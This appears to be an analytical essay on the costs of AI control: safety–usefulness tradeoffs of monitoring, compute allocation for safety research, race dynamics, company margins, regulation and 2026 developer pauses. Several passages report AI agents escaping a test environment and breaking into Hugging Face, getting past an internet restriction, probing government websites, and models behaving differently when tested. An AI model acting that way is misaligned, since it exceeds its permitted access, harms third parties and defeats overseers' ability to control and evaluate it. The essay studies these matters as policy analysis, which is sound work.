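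At 2.5% the ceiling doesn't restrict anything, so lowering it slightly loses no usefulness. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) finds the same for limits on financial risk, where tightening a limit slightly loses nothing if a stricter one already applies. As the ceiling falls, each further reduction loses at least as much usefulness as the previous one of the same size. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* (2026) proves a similar result for systems in which AI agents start other agents under a shared risk budget.

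The calculation for the 60/40 mixture assumes that the developer assigns tasks at random and that risk is spread evenly over them. If most of the risk comes from a few sensitive tasks, the developer can beat 81 points at 0.4% by giving those tasks to the weak model and the rest to the strong one. If only the strong model can do the sensitive tasks, the mixture will remove less risk than calculated.

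### Tradeoffs measured in tests

Experiments on AI control from 2023 to 2025 generally reported that developers could keep much of a strong model's usefulness while lowering the measured risk, at least in test settings. Work on related problems, such as stopping outsiders from misusing an agent, gives similar results but also shows that the measurements are rough.

*DreamGuard* (2026) compares seven guard systems for AI agents on 100 test cases, 48 of them unsafe and 52 harmless. Without a guard, the agent handled 9 of the unsafe cases safely and completed 49 of the harmless ones. With the paper's own guard, it handled 35 safely and completed 47. None of the other six guards beat DreamGuard on either measure, so the frontier between safety and usefulness has only two options, no guard and DreamGuard. The measured loss of usefulness is two tasks out of 52. Chance could have erased that loss,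 and a few more failures would have doubled or tripled it. The gain in safety is clear, but 52 tasks are too few to measure how much usefulness is lost in exchange.

A developer can also trace a curve of safety against usefulness by adjusting a single system. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) does this by varying how much risk its guard lets an agent accumulate over a series of steps. With all four underlying models tested, a smaller allowance led the guard to block more high-risk steps but also to reject more harmless work.

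Some researchers doubt that safety and usefulness conflict much in practice. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) cites a test in which an agent with a defence against data theft completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. It predicts that companies will more than make up this loss, because better safeguards let them give agents work they would otherwise withhold.

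The invented example shows how the prediction could be right even though the frontier slopes downwards. If the ceiling is 0.6% and nobody has developed any checks, the developer can give only 26% of tasks to the strong model and has to leave the rest to the weak one, for a usefulness of about 70.5. Light checks raise that to 95. They therefore add 24.5 points of usefulness for a developer who respects the ceiling, but remove 5 for one who would ignore it. The prediction, like the general case for using checks, is strongest for organisations that would otherwise hold back. The 77% figure doesn't test the prediction, because it comes from measuring performance on a fixed set of tasks, not how many tasks a company was willing to delegate.

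### Why a measured curve may not hold in use

Test tasks are narrow. They are usually short enough to run many times and have results that a program can score, while an agent inside a company may work for days on something that nobody can score until much later. Light checks that reduce usefulness by 5% on the test could reduce it much less on routine office work, or much more on long research tasks, where false alarms have many chances to occur.

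The risk figure depends even more on the test's design. DreamGuard deliberately included 48 unsafe cases, so its scores measure how often harm gets through when something goes wrong, but they don't measure how often something goes wrong. To estimate yearly risk from a test score, the developer has to multiply it by the chance that the strong model will attempt serious harm that year, which nobody knows.

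A different guess about the chance of an attempt can change which options are on the frontier, so two people could agree on every test result and still disagree about what to do. Suppose half of the strong model's attempts succeed without checks and 15% succeed with light checks. If the chance of an attempt is 4% a year, the risks are 2.0% and 0.6%, as in the example. If the chance is 0.4%, the risks fall to 0.2% and 0.06%. The weak model's risk stays at 0.1% if it comes from ordinary mistakes, so the weak model is now both less useful and more dangerous than the strong model with light checks. With a risk ceiling of 0.4%, the developer wouldn't need checks on the strong model.

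Tests also assume a particular opponent. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* measured its curves under one type of attack, and a guard that does well against it may do worse against another. In AI control the opponent is the model itself, which may behave differently in a test than elsewhere. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for an international scientific assessment, reports that models can alter their behaviour according to context, which makes safety testing harder. A cautious developer can assume a stronger opponent than the model has shown itself to be, but this raises the measured risk of every arrangement that uses the strong model.

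Some of the errors make checks look worse than they are. Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, argues that testing an AI system alone misses what it adds when people are also looking for problems. Two reviewers who each miss 20% of problems will together miss only 4% if their mistakes are unrelated, but still 20% if they always miss the same ones. An imperfect automatic check can therefore be valuable alongside tired or inattentive people, provided that it misses different problems than they do. Radpour writes about laboratory safety, but the same arithmetic applies to any pair of checks.

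A curve can also go out of date. If the model doing the work improves faster than the one checking it, the checker will miss more, and the developer will have to give up more usefulness to meet the same risk ceiling. Suppose a new strong model scores 120 points without checks, at a risk of 4%, and the old light checks reduce its score to 114 and its risk to 2%. To meet the 0.4% ceiling, the developer can give it only 16% of tasks and must leave the rest to the weak model, which brings the total to 68.5 points. The previous strong model gave 81 points under the same ceiling, so the developer should keep using that model until the checks improve.

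*The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) reaches a related result in an economic model of firms that face cyberattacks. More capable AI can reduce how much AI a firm should deploy, but only when the losses from a breach are so severe that the added security burden outweighs the added productivity. Past a certain level of capability, the productivity gains outweigh the burden again, and the firm should deploy more. Whether this result applies to AI control depends on how quickly checkers improve, which the model doesn't cover.

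### Who should give up the computing

These examples all treat lost usefulness as a single quantity, but a developer that needs more computing power for safety has to take it from a particular use. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) asks whether it should come from customers or from the research that makes models more capable. The paper is about safety research rather than checks on each task, but both use the same computers, and the AI Futures Project counts better monitoring as one use of safety computing.

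Gan imagines a regulator who minimises risk under a limit on what customers lose, whereas the earlier problem was to maximise usefulness under a ceiling on risk. Gan models one AI laboratory from the point at which AI fully automates software engineering to the point at which it outperforms top experts at almost every mental task. At full speed this takes 18 months. The laboratory gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and its total computing power doubles every six months.

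The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Part of the risk grows with every month a dangerous AI model is in use, and part comes with each gain in capability, however fast or slow. Safety research adds knowledge that reduces all later risk by the same proportion, so earlier research reduces more of the total risk. The regulator allows customers to lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and allows no stage of progress to arrive more than 12 months late.

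Taking computing from customers reduces their service now but doesn't delay progress. Taking it from capability research slows progress, which allows more safety knowledge to build up before each new level of capability but also keeps dangerous models in use for longer. On balance, moving a share of computing from capability research cuts 25% more risk than moving the same share from customers. But slower research also makes customers wait longer for better models and for the computing freed when the research ends.

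The loss from that wait depends on how much of the extra computing customers could use. If they could use all of it, taking computing from customers would remove about a third more risk than taking it from research, for the same loss of services. If they could use none of it, research would be the better source by about the same margin. The break-even point is 63.5% of all computing. If customers could use more than that after the research is finished, the computing for extra safety work should come from them, and if they could use less, some should also come from capability research.

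The threshold depends heavily on the assumptions. Raising the share of computing initially in capability research from 50% to 65% raises the threshold from 63.5% to 97.4%. If the value of extra service to customers falls off faster than Gan assumes, the threshold can exceed 100%, which means the computing should come from research however much of it customers could use. A larger allowance for lost services also favours taking computing from research, because each further cut to customers' service hurts them more than the last.

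Gan applies the result to Anthropic's accounts, which show that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. The model favours taking computing from capability research once that research uses more than 64% of the total, so on these figures the computing should come from research. However, the 73% also includes free users and Anthropic's internal use, so research's own share may be below 64%. The same calculation for 2025 gives at least 62%, just below the threshold.

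In Gan's paper, taking the extra computing from customers and using most of it early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%. These are not forecasts, because the starting risks are assumptions. The AI Futures Project offered the 75% "for the sake of example", and Gan chose the 25% as a lower case. Another of the project's example figures is that careful regulation could lower the 75% to about 40%. Gan treats this drop as the effect of a 12-month pause and uses it to set the productivity of safety research.

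The model estimates how much the extra safety research reduces risk. It measures risk as a cumulative hazard H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). As the probability falls from 75% to 51%, H falls from 1.39 to 0.71, so the extra research removes about 49% of the hazard. With a starting probability of 25%, the same cut in hazard lowers the probability to 14%. Anybody with a different starting estimate can apply the same percentage, but it is only as reliable as the assumed productivity. It also depends on the danger ending once AI outperforms the experts. In a variant where the danger continues after that point, one fixed plan with the same 11.5% allowance leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

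Gan lists other limits of the model. It measures services as an index, not as revenue, so it can't be used to work out who bears the cost in money. It covers one regulated laboratory with no aims of its own. The 12-month deadline stands in for rivals, but the model leaves out how they would react. The spending plans are the best that a search found among fairly simple ones, so better plans may exist.

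A companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), sets a ceiling on monthly risk in the same kind of laboratory, which is closer to the problem at the start of this section. Without safety knowledge, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so research has to halve it nearly six times. That takes at least 17.2 months at the assumed productivity, even if all computing is devoted to safety research. Development must finish within 30 months, so if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed (17.2 ÷ 30), no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

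The cost to customers also depends on how productive safety research is. At the assumed productivity, the cheapest plan of the kind Gan studies starts with 7.5 months of safety research and costs customers 4.1% of the value of five years' services. A plan designed to work even if safety research is much less productive costs them 13%. Better evidence about productivity could therefore save customers more than half of that 13%, but nobody has yet measured how much risk a month of safety research removes.

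## Why competition makes the cost hard to pay

A developer that knew exactly how much risk its checks removed might still not pay for them, either because it lacked the money or because it expected to lose by spending it. Whether a developer can afford the checks depends on how much it earns after the cost of running its models. Whether it is willing to pay also depends on who would suffer the harm the checks are meant to prevent and on what its rivals do.

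### What the margins allow

*Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026) estimated that OpenAI had revenue of about $6 billion and inference costs of about $4 billion in the four months from August to December 2025, when GPT-5 was its main model. Anthropic's 2026 prospectus provides later figures from the company's own accounts. Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.38 billion on serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The table adds a hypothetical 20% overhead for both companies, based on OpenAI's estimate for its own monitoring.

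| | OpenAI, August–December 2025 | Anthropic, January–June 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Revenue | $6 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of running models for users | $4 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Left over | $2 billion | $13.91 billion |
| Checks at 20% | $0.8 billion | $0.48 billion |
| Left over with checks | $1.2 billion | $13.43 billion |
| Price rise that would cover the checks | 13% | 3% |

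The checks take 40% of what OpenAI had left but only 3% of what Anthropic had. The columns aren't perfectly comparable, because OpenAI's costs include serving free users and Anthropic's don't. Adding free users at Tom's Hardware's highest estimate, $0.64 billion, would raise Anthropic's bill for checks to about $0.60 billion, which hardly changes the result. The period chosen matters more. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic took in $1.16 billion and spent $1.02 billion on serving customers, so a 20% overhead would have turned a small surplus into a small loss.

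The money left over also has to pay for everything else. Sevilla and colleagues think salaries, marketing and administration used up the rest of OpenAI's $2 billion, so the company roughly broke even before any spending on research. Another $0.8 billion in costs would have meant a clear loss. Anthropic had a wide margin but still made an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

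Control mostly concerns a developer's own use of its models, which the cost of serving customers doesn't include. Applying the 20% to all of Anthropic's computing, including training, gives an upper limit. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026) puts that computing at $18.8 billion for the first nine months of the year, so the checks would cost at most $3.8 billion. That would use up nearly all of the company's $4.1 billion adjusted operating profit, which excludes items such as pay in shares. But Anthropic also had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, enough to pay for checks at that rate for more than 25 years.

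Computing may be harder to get than money. According to the prospectus, "customer demand exceeds available compute". If Anthropic could get no more computing for customers, a 20% overhead for checks would leave only five sixths of the existing supply for customers' work. Revenue for the half-year would then fall by up to $2.7 billion, more than five times the cost of the checks. The real loss would be smaller, since the company could drop its least valuable work first, take computing from research or rent more at short notice. It rented $5.0 billion worth on short-term contracts in the third quarter, at much higher prices than on its long-term contracts.

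Anthropic has also accepted losses of this size for other reasons. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, more than the $480 million in the table. On these figures, Anthropic can afford checks. But price cuts attract customers, and most checks don't because customers can't see them.

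### When most of the harm falls on others

Suppose, using invented numbers, that checks cost a developer $50 million a year and prevent an expected loss of $140 million. Society as a whole gains $90 million. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the loss, it spends $50 million to save itself $14 million, and is $36 million worse off. The checks save the developer money only if it would bear more than about 36% of the loss (50 ÷ 140). Economists call the part of the loss that falls on other people an externality.

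A company can choose to count harm to others. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation, which Delaware law requires to "balance the pecuniary interests of our stockholders" with the interests of people its conduct affects and with its stated public purpose. Its directors therefore have a stronger legal basis than most for paying for the checks in the example. But the duty doesn't specify how much weight each interest should get, and under Delaware law only stockholders can sue to enforce it, not the people who would bear the other nine tenths of the loss.

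### How a rival changes the decision

Competition can stop a developer from buying checks even when the checks would save it more money than they cost. Suppose there are two developers, and each would bear $60 million of the $140 million loss that its own checks would prevent. Without competition, either would spend $50 million on checks to save that $60 million. But a developer that skips checks can sell a cheaper and faster product, and if only one skips them, it takes customers worth $30 million a year from the other.

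Each developer's yearly result, in millions of dollars, then depends on both choices:

| | Rival checks | Rival skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developer checks | −50 | −80 |
| Developer skips | −30 | −60 |

Whatever the rival does, a developer is $20 million better off skipping. So both skip and each loses $60 million, although each would have lost only $50 million if both had checked. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it arises only when developers bear a middling share of the harm:

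| Share of the loss the developer bears | Without a rival | With a rival | Would the two welcome a rule that made both check? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% ($14 million) | Skips | Both skip | No |
| 43% ($60 million) | Checks | Both skip | Yes |
| 60% ($84 million) | Checks | Both check | They don't need one |

People who worry about a race to the bottom often confuse the first two rows. In the first, the companies are content and only outsiders lose, so the companies have strong reason to lobby against a rule. In the second, the companies have a selfish reason to ask for one. An AI company that calls for regulation may be in the second situation, or it may want a rule that hurts its rivals more than itself.

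The dilemma also assumes that each company decides only once. If the two compete year after year, each can keep its checks for as long as the other does. A company that skips them earns $20 million more in the first year but $10 million less in every later year, because the other then skips them too. Keeping the checks is worthwhile if a company values each year's profit at least two thirds as much as the previous year's. A company that expects the next year or two to settle the race will care less about later years. Each company must also be able to tell whether the other is checking, and monitoring inside a rival's research department is very hard to observe.

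### A race with one winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a harsher kind of competition, in which teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

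A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the teams don't care who wins safely, and if e is 1, a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by an amount d. If the leader chooses safety s, the other team can overtake it by choosing slightly less than s − d. Doing so is worth about s − d, while letting the leader win is worth s × (1 − e). The second team therefore overtakes whenever s is greater than d ÷ e, so the most safety the leader can afford is:

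s = d ÷ e (or 1, if that is smaller)

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead or halving the enmity raises safety to 0.8 and cuts the chance of disaster to 20%. With no lead, safety falls to zero and disaster is certain. Both teams would much prefer that both took full precautions, because that would prevent disaster and still give each an even chance of winning. In the model, knowing more about one another's capabilities can also make the teams more dangerous, since two teams that know they are level have the strongest reason to take risks.

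In the model, there is one prize and safety directly reduces speed. Today's market isn't much like that. Several companies sell similar AI systems, and a developer can often spend computing power on checks without falling behind by the same proportion. 80,000 Hours (2026), a careers advice organisation, argues that competition could come to resemble the model once AI does most AI research. At present, a company that pauses for a month falls about a month behind. If its rival's research were fully automated, it might fall several months behind, and the gap would keep widening. 80,000 Hours concedes that nobody knows whether this would happen. But Rijo quotes new text in Anthropic's amended prospectus, which says internal estimates "indicate that we may imminently meet" the company's own definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI.

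### What could make checks worth buying

In the two-developer example, a developer buys checks only if the harm it would bear without them exceeds the cost of the checks plus the profit from customers it would lose by checking. Liability makes the developer bear more of the harm. If courts made each developer pay more than $80 million of the $140 million, both would check without any agreement. Anthropic's prospectus lists catastrophic or existential risks from AI models among the dangers that could expose it to product liability (Muppidi and Hirsch, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*). In one lawsuit, advocacy groups accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm (Moran 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

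Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay out more than it is worth, and it would not deter anyone from risking a catastrophe that left no working courts. Anthropic was worth about $2 trillion after its listing in November 2026. Suppose it could spend $5 billion on checks that remove a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $20 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss to society is $20 billion, so society should want the checks. But the company's own expected loss is at most $2 billion, so it would rationally skip them even if every court were certain to rule against it.

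If customers value reliability, checking reduces the developer's profit by less, and may even increase it. In the example, checks become worthwhile once they cost the developer less than $10 million in lost business. The early evidence is discouraging. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* notes that OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with stricter safeguards than Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, which were more widely adopted, though the products also differed in other ways. Customers who access a model through their own software can switch especially easily.

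Business customers may be more careful buyers. According to Muppidi and Hirsch, five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and many of its customers could reduce or cancel their spending at any time. Those five spent an average of about $1.7 billion each over the period, so Anthropic has a strong reason to avoid an incident that would drive even one of them away. But customers mostly reward protection they can notice. They can tell when an agent deletes their files, but they have no easy way to compare how closely two developers watch the agents in their own laboratories. The market therefore probably rewards control least inside those laboratories, where its proponents most want it.

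A secure lead also makes it easier to pay for control, because customers have no better model to switch to. But leads in AI have been short. Sevilla and colleagues judge that Google's Gemini 3 Pro arguably overtook the GPT-5 base model within three months. During GPT-5's four months as the main model, OpenAI earned about $2 billion after inference costs, less than half of the roughly $5 billion it had spent on research in the four months before launch. A company with so little time to earn back its investment will be reluctant to spend money on safety. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes further pressure from investors, who expect steadily better models from companies valued in the trillions of dollars.

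A rule that binds everyone doesn't depend on any of these conditions. 80,000 Hours discusses checkpoints, under which a company whose model reached a dangerous level of ability would have to prove it could control the model before making it more powerful. An outside body would set the levels and judge the proof. In the two-developer example, such a rule would make both companies buy checks and leave each $10 million better off. The proof is the weak point, because current models can often detect when they are being tested. If regulators accept poor evidence, the cheapest checks that pass will become the standard.

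### Two policies that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI announced a new version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets safeguards for its most dangerous models. OpenAI warned that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge that it was adjusting the requirements, and judge that doing so would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. Its safeguards would also have to stay more protective than the other developer's.

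OpenAI justified the clause by arguing that a rival's unsafe release raises the danger for everyone, so OpenAI's own safeguards can prevent less of it. 80,000 Hours reads the clause as a promise to cut corners if somebody else does. This reading leaves out the conditions but is right about the incentive. A developer can easily stay more protective than a careless rival, and that standard drops as the rival becomes more careless.

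OpenAI's reasoning is also much stronger for misuse than for control. If criminals can get the same help from another company's model, refusing them protects fewer people. But OpenAI's unmonitored agents are no less dangerous when a rival's agents are unmonitored too, and they add to the danger from the rival's. On a strict reading of the clause's conditions, OpenAI could hardly ever use it to justify weaker checks on its own models.

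Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to stop training more capable models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor reported in February 2026 that, under version 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful companies would set the pace of development and the world could end up less safe. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

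This is close to what the leading team does in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a team can be only as careful as its lead allows. The argument is sound if the company really is more careful than its competitors and would lose its influence by pausing. But every competitor can believe this about itself. If none thinks it has a significant lead, none pauses, and an outsider cannot easily tell whether a company is right about its position or has found a convenient excuse.

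The AI blogger Zvi takes a harsher view in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. He reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic will not slow down by itself, apart from admitting outside evaluators, and that it is playing down its willingness to pay real costs for safety. He adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI. A prospectus is a poor guide to willingness, though, because companies write it for investors and have reason to sound ordinary. On the day of the listing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. His promise goes further than the policy because he made no exception for a company without a lead over its rivals.

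Neither policy sets a budget for routine checks. A company can refuse to pause and still spend 20% extra on monitoring. Refusing may make that spending easier, because the company keeps earning money.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a common standard. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary code, which Meta refused to sign, explains how to comply. It lists loss of control among the risks and calls for outside evaluators in many cases. The Act applies to models on the European market, so it's less clear how far it covers a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

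Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of their worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Anthropic, 3% of revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is about $1.0 billion, while checking all its computing over the same period would have cost up to $3.8 billion. A developer that considered only the fine might therefore risk it, but the Commission can also order a model off the market, which would cost far more.

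Another part of the Act would impose a running cost more directly, because it requires human oversight of AI systems in high-risk uses, such as hiring. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. The law expressly covers the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight, so it deals with control more directly than the European rules do. But each company writes its own framework, and one that promises little monitoring can comply for a fraction of what it would cost to monitor everything. The law doesn't require an outside audit. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027. South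 Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks, with a grace period of at least a year before any fines.

None of these laws makes competitors bear a comparable running cost, because none sets a minimum amount of monitoring, a number of human reviewers or a ceiling on the risk from a developer's own agents. Even a law that did might affect companies very unevenly. At the margins calculated earlier, the same 20% overhead would require one company to raise its prices by 3% and the other by 13%, and the second might lose many of its customers to the first. Some customers might also move to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mills notes that these can be cheaper. A rule about developers' monitoring on their own computers would not apply to the people running these models.

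## What developers have paid, and declined to pay, up to December 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic gave up computing power, time and staff for safety, although no law set the amount. Much of this followed an incident in July, when OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. Some of the examples below are one-time sacrifices rather than checks on each task, but they show what a developer will give up when safety and speed conflict.

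| What the developer gave up | What prompted it | Who required it | Who bore the cost | Outside verification |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: computing for wider monitoring, from August | The break-in and Astra's cyber abilities | OpenAI | OpenAI, at least for internal work | None published |
| OpenAI: two weeks of some training, announced in August | The same | OpenAI, partly under its own policy | OpenAI, and users of later models | Outsiders reviewed the break-in, not the pause |
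| OpenAI: work on its strongest models, September | Agents evading restrictions | OpenAI | OpenAI | None published |
| OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Unauthorised behaviour in tests | OpenAI | OpenAI and its customers | Anyone could see that it did not go on sale |
| Anthropic: at least six weeks before training its next model | No particular incident, by its own account | Anthropic | Anthropic | None, though its prospectus mentions a delay |
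| Anthropic: 14 days before new models assist capability research | The prospect of AI building its own successors | Anthropic | Anthropic's researchers | None published |
| Anthropic: the work of over 100 technical staff | The same concerns as the training delay | Anthropic | Its capability teams | None published |

### Who pays for the monitoring

In August, OpenAI announced monitoring whose cost it put at about 20% of the inference computing being monitored. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson told The Register that the cost reflects internal research and that OpenAI will not pass it on to customers. OpenAI does not expect to make a profit until at least 2030, so for now its investors are in effect paying. Customers could still lose out if the monitors use computers that would otherwise have served them.

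The spokesperson's explanation fits the August system, which covered only internal work. By November, monitoring had spread to most outside use of the frontier models. Monitoring a customer's agent is part of the cost of serving that customer, so the explanation no longer accounts for the full cost of monitoring. OpenAI may well absorb the cost of monitoring customers' use too, but the August statement does not commit it to do so.

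OpenAI's monitoring bill has probably grown a lot. Suppose the monitored work made up 10% of its inference in August and 80% in November (invented numbers). At an overhead of 20%, monitoring would have added 2% to the cost of all inference in August and 16% in November. If customers' work is easier to check and the average overhead fell to 5%, monitoring would still have added 4% in November, twice as much as in August. The overhead would have to fall to 2.5% to keep the added cost at 2%. OpenAI spent roughly $1 billion a month on running models for users in late 2025. At that level of spending, 2% is $20 million a month, 4% is $40 million and 16% is $160 million.

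Before July, OpenAI had declined to pay for monitoring this broad. Its earlier monitors mainly covered internal deployments and the largest reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest work. OpenAI acknowledges that they "were not applied to all inference and training runs using tools". The test that led to the break-in was an evaluation, which doesn't clearly belong to either group. OpenAI's focus seemed reasonable, since those workloads combine strong models with access to sensitive systems. But a developer that monitors only the work it considers most dangerous can miss incidents in work whose risk it has underestimated.

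### Two pauses in training

OpenAI stopped some work immediately. On July 20 it shut down the service that its training runs used to execute code, then restored it with heavy restrictions. It also paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or reach the internet through tools, and decided case by case which work could resume. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold until August 28. OpenAI says the security work "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gives no amount.

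Fortune notes that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had committed the company to pausing development of a model that reached the "Critical" level of risk, and OpenAI thought that Astra might have reached it. This was still the first time OpenAI had paused any part of its development over safety. The company had written the policy and was already rewriting it, so it could have changed the rule instead of following it. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay.

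OpenAI paused without waiting for Anthropic, its closest rival, to do the same. The Next Web reports that days earlier, Anthropic had cited its 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models while its safeguards held. By the end of August, Anthropic had disclosed its own pause, in some of its higher-risk training environments. A public break-in had given OpenAI separate reasons to stop, which the simple two-developer game leaves out. In that game, neither company gives up anything unless the other does too. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom told Axios that OpenAI's effort looked genuine, but that how long it lasted would depend on market pressure and on how hard alignment is to verify.

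A pause for one model costs less than it appears to if the computers can do something else. OpenAI published figures for what happened after August 7, when new security restrictions limited where Astra could run. Over the following week, the number of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models) assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These percentages also imply how large the two groups were. If Astra-class models had A chips before the restrictions and the others had B:

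0.85 × 0.592 × A = 0.172 × B, so B ≈ 2.9 × A

total lost = 0.15 × 0.592 × A ÷ (A + B) ≈ 2%

Astra-class models had about a quarter of the chips in these workloads, and restricting them reduced the total by only about 2%. OpenAI lost the difference in value between the Astra research and whatever its researchers did instead. That loss could be large, because Astra was its best model, but it is much less than what OpenAI would have lost by leaving a quarter of the chips idle. The restrictions also did little to slow research on its other models. These figures cover a single week, starting after the sharp fall in training that followed the July 20 shutdown, for which OpenAI gives no comparable figures.

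The second pause, in September, was wider. OpenAI announced that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India traced the decision to September 20, when an agent in a training run got past a restriction on internet access. The Associated Press linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI made the restart conditional on additional safeguards and set no date. That is a better rule for safety than a fixed two weeks, but nobody can know the cost in advance, and outsiders have to trust the company to say when the safeguards are good enough.

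### Models held back from customers

OpenAI also withheld a product. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI decided on September 28 to halt GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns. The company had planned to release the model in October. Customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra, and by November GPT-6.2 Astra was on OpenAI's price list. If GPT-6.2 did everything GPT-6.1 would have done, customers waited only weeks, and OpenAI lost whatever extra business the better model would have brought in during that time.

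Anthropic has made a longer sacrifice of this kind. It held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that this had probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to the Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker*. Amodei also writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but he does not put a figure on the revenue. Zvi accepts only part of this in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

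Amodei's essay came out on November 30. A CNN report carried by Scripps News says that Anthropic has paused the general release of new advanced models, and quotes him as saying that setbacks in launching models have led to "costly delays". But Anthropic had kept releasing models throughout the autumn. Claude Opus 5.5 came out on September 22, ten days after Amodei first called on the industry to slow down, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 followed on November 9, ten days before the company's shares began trading. The essay is therefore evidence that Anthropic is holding back its next products, but not that it sold less during the autumn.

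A developer that holds back a model may lose less to Chinese rivals than to American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models and methods. When American companies delay their releases, Chinese companies have less to learn from, so the gap may stay about the same. The article predicts that the American companies would lose money, though not necessarily to Chinese ones. This assumes that the American companies delay together. If only Anthropic waits, its customers can buy from OpenAI, and Chinese developers can learn from OpenAI's models.

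### Six weeks and fourteen days

The same essay announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) quotes Amodei's reasons, which were to improve "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". (The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who stole them could run it.) Amodei says no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if it is not satisfied by January.

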